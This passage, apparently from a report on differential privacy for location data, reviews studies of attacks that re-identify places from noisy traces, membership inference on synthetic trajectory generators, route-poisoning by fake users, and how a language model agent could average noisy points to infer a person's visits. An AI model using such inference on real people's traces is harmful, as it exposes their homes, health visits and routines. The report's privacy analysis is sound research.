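For example, suppose the reported point lies 40 metres from a hotel and 120 metres from a school, with the teacher's ε of 0.0069 per metre. The noise formula gives the hotel a weight of 0.76 and the school 0.43. If the adversary believes a woman of her age is five times as likely to be in a school as in a hotel on a weekday morning, the school becomes the better guess, with a probability of about 74%.

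Schneider and colleagues tried this on 55,650 simulated visits in New York and on the home addresses of registered voters in North Carolina, about 310,000 in Charlotte and 20,500 in a rural area. The table shows the attack's success in the runs they used to choose which demographic facts to include. The average displacement follows from the noise formula.

| ε per metre | Average displacement | New York places identified | North Carolina homes identified |
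|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 400 m | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 200 m | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 40 m | 26.5% | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 m | 41.8% | 35.6% |
| 0.5 | 4 m | 77.2% | 97.2% |

In the headline result, the attack identifies almost half of places at an ε of 0.1 per metre. Schneider and colleagues describe this as blurring locations by about 50 metres, but the average displacement is only 20 metres. The attack doesn't break the mathematical guarantee, which is very weak at that setting. With noise like the teacher's, it identifies only a few percent of places from a single report. The study didn't test repeated reports.

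Knowing someone's demographic traits generally didn't help locate them, although it did for some groups. Students, for instance, were easier to locate on weekdays because they were likely to be at a school or university. Rural locations were the easiest to recover because the circle contained fewer places.

The adversary did much better when it knew ε, so Schneider and colleagues recommend keeping ε secret when using this kind of noise. I give that advice little weight, since if an app contains a fixed ε, anyone who inspects the code can find it, and someone with many reports from one home can estimate it from their spread. Secrecy would also prevent users from checking how much protection they get.

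### Defences tried on the Nagoya data

Mishra and colleagues used the reconstructed Nagoya data to test whether three stronger defences would have worked. All three change the places but not the times, so the holidays and the typhoon would probably still have revealed the dates.

| Method | Setting | What still leaked | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar Laplace noise on every point | Radius of 1 km | Nagoya was still the best match; errors in home estimates grew, but only to a limited extent | No separate score |
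| Random replacement of cells | ε of 2 or less per point | Home and work were much harder to recover | Population counts badly distorted |
| Random replacement of cells | ε of 6 or more per point | Home and work were recoverable at close to the original rate | Population counts mostly intact |
| Shuffling each person's cells | One setting | Nagoya was still the best match, with a correlation of 40%; home and work estimates were poor | Nearly unusable |

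The noise in the first test was fairly strong. If a radius of 1 km means a ratio of 4 between places that far apart, the average point moved 1.4 km, or about three cells. But the city's overall shape survives that much noise. The test took each person's most frequent night-time cell as their home, and an adversary who averaged the night-time points instead would probably have done better.

The second method keeps the true cell with a certain probability and otherwise reports a random one. With *k* cells, that probability is:

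e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

The Nagoya grid has 40,000 cells, so even with an ε of 6 only about 1% of the reported cells are true. Repeated reports can still reveal a person's home. If a phone reports from home 600 times over the 75 days, about six of those reports give the true cell. The other 594 scatter so widely that hardly any other cell comes up three times, so the home stands out. With an ε of 2, the phone would probably never report its true cell, which protects the home but also removes most of the information that planners want.

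The third test's result is surprising. If the method shuffled each person's cells independently across the whole grid, total activity would be almost uniform, with no trace of Nagoya. Either the shuffle preserved more of the map than its description suggests, or the match was partly luck. Shuffling also leaves the pattern of trips between a person's places intact, and that pattern alone can single someone out.

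Mishra and colleagues conclude that current methods can't protect detailed traces without severely reducing their usefulness. Their tests support this for methods that add noise to individual points. They didn't test PrivTrace, which aims to protect whole trajectories, because it needs too much computation for a dataset as large as theirs.

### Publishing invented traces

Instead of blurring real traces, a publisher can train a model on them and release synthetic traces. Bouras and colleagues found that developers of such generators often assume synthetic traces are inherently private and don't test whether they are. They tested four generators by trying to identify which real traces had been in the training data. Three attacks did no better than guessing, but the attack on MoveSim had an AUC of 0.70, which corresponds to about 64% accuracy if half the traces tested come from the training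 data.

The attacker in these tests had the generator's internal parameters. In MoveSim's case, it used the discriminator, the part of the system trained to tell real traces from invented ones. Someone with only the invented traces couldn't run this attack, but a better attack might succeed against the three generators that withstood this one.

Developers can train a generator of synthetic trajectories with differential privacy by capping how much each real trajectory influences the model and adding noise to every update. Buchholz and colleagues tested three types of generator trained this way with an ε of 10. On 1.6 million taxi trips in Porto, the best private models reproduced the overall shape of the city's traffic, which may be enough for a rough density map, but not its road network. On GeoLife, which has about 70,000 trajectories from 182 people, the results were largely unusable.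 Even with an ε of 50, the generated GeoLife points were 2.5 times as far from the real distribution as those from the same model without privacy. The type of generator that worked best without privacy wasn't the best with it.

The ε of 10 also applies to each trajectory, not each person. The Porto trips came from 442 taxis, so each taxi contributed about 2,800 training trips on average. Multiplying ε by the number of trips gives each driver an ε of about 28,000, which is almost no protection, though a passenger who took only one ride still gets the stated protection.

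Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-aware Road-network Trajectory Synthesis under Local Differential Privacy*, avoid the need for a trusted collector. Their method, TrajRACE, works as follows:

1. The car matches its trip to a road map and cuts it into pieces of up to 30 road segments.
2. For each turn, it reports the current segment truthfully and the next segment with noise, choosing only among roads that actually connect.
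3. It adds more noise to turns near the start, the end or a long stop, and where there are few roads to choose from.
4. The server estimates how often drivers take each turn and uses the estimates to invent trips.

On three datasets, the invented trips matched real traffic density with at least 41.6% less error than the best earlier method that also adds noise on the device.

The second step is weak because each next segment becomes the current segment of the following report, which the car sends truthfully. If the server could link one car's reports, for instance by internet address and arrival time, it could read almost the whole route. The reports contain no name or order, but the protection depends on keeping them unlinkable, which the noise doesn't do.

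One reported gain is also hard to reconcile with the privacy budget. In a test on ride-hailing data from Chengdu, adding more noise to risky turns cut the share that the car reported truthfully from 70% to 54%. But a total ε of 1, spread over about 26 turns, leaves about 0.04 for each, and changing that amount should shift the share by roughly one percentage point.

### Language models and noisy traces

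There seems to be no published test of a language model on location traces with differentially private noise. The closest evidence comes from photos. *GeoCloak* (2026) alters minor clues in a picture so that models misjudge where it was taken. Attackers named the right city for 9.9% of the photos altered by GeoCloak, averaged over 11 combinations of model and method, compared with 19.7% and 24.5% for two earlier defences. These defences have no formal guarantee, and the result is weak evidence about traces.

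A language model agent can average repeated points with a few lines of code, so noise that fails against ordinary software would fail against an agent too. The model's general knowledge would then help it choose among the places near a noisy point. It could also use the times of visits, which planar Laplace noise doesn't change.

An attacker can also use the connections between points to rule out false locations. A phone on a motorway at 13:00 can't be in a field several kilometres away at 13:02. *Road Network-Aware Personalized Trajectory Protection with Differential Privacy under Spatiotemporal Correlations* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method to counter this. It works out where the user could plausibly be at each moment, given the roads and the previous position, and chooses a false location from those places. The method did better than earlier ones in simulations, but the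 paper doesn't test it against a language model.

Noise can also create false facts. Suppose the noisy point stored for the teacher's weekly supermarket stop lands on a casino. A model that ignores the noise would write "Casino, Thursday 17:32" in her diary every week, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it. Differential privacy gives her deniability, but only with someone who knows that the point is noisy.

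### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what a release reveals about the people in the data, but not what it reveals about people in general, which others can apply to anyone. Suppose a differentially private study finds that 60% of drivers who visit a cancer clinic twice a week are patients. An insurer that buys a driver's location trace could use the finding to raise her premium, even if she never took part in the study. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the finding would have been nearly the same with or without her data.

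Bouras and colleagues similarly note that differential privacy does not protect generators against attacks that extract facts about a dataset as a whole, such as its demographic make-up. Better noise could not fix this, since the purpose of publishing statistics is to let people learn about groups. This limit matters a great deal for language models because their guesses rely on general knowledge. Training a model with differential privacy could stop it from repeating the teacher's diary, but if someone supplied her log, the model could still use general knowledge to infer what her regular visits to a cancer clinic suggest.

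The other problem is that an assistant often needs its user's location. A weather forecast still works with an error of 290 metres, but directions from the wrong street are useless. For searches, the phone can request results for a larger area and filter them itself. To be 95% sure of finding every restaurant within 300 metres of the teacher, it would have to request all those within about 980 metres of the noisy point. That is nearly 11 times the area, which is manageable for restaurants.

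This approach works only if the assistant's other data don't reveal the location. If a cloud assistant can read "oncology, 13:15" in the teacher's calendar, blurring her coordinates hides very little from it. When the model runs on her phone, noise is useful only for the data the phone sends out.

### Where it works

Differential privacy works best for statistics about many people that don't depend on any one of them. An electricity company, for example, needs to know how much power a district uses but not when the teacher showers. Suppose it adds up the use of 5,000 homes in one half hour, counting at most 3 kilowatt-hours from each. With an ε of 0.1, the noise on the total has a standard deviation of about 42 kilowatt-hours, or less than 0.01 per home. The total is still accurate, but the noise is about forty times the teacher's evening peak of 1.05 kilowatt-hours. Publishing all 48 totals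 for a day raises ε to 4.8, so the company should publish only the ones it needs.

Differential privacy suits aggregate statistics such as traffic counts, average battery wear and the share of homes that use a certain feature. But if the noise is added on the device, the collector can't easily check whether the answers are honest. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who wants certain routes to look popular, such as a taxi company faking congestion to send its rivals on detours. When fake users made up 20% of participants, the score measuring how often the chosen routes appeared rose more than fourfold.

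Fake accounts can cost as little as three cents each, so this is a serious problem for a free app. A carmaker or electricity company is in a better position because it can require each report to come from a car or meter it has registered. The company would have to check this without learning which device sent which report, or the check would undo some of the protection that the noise provides.
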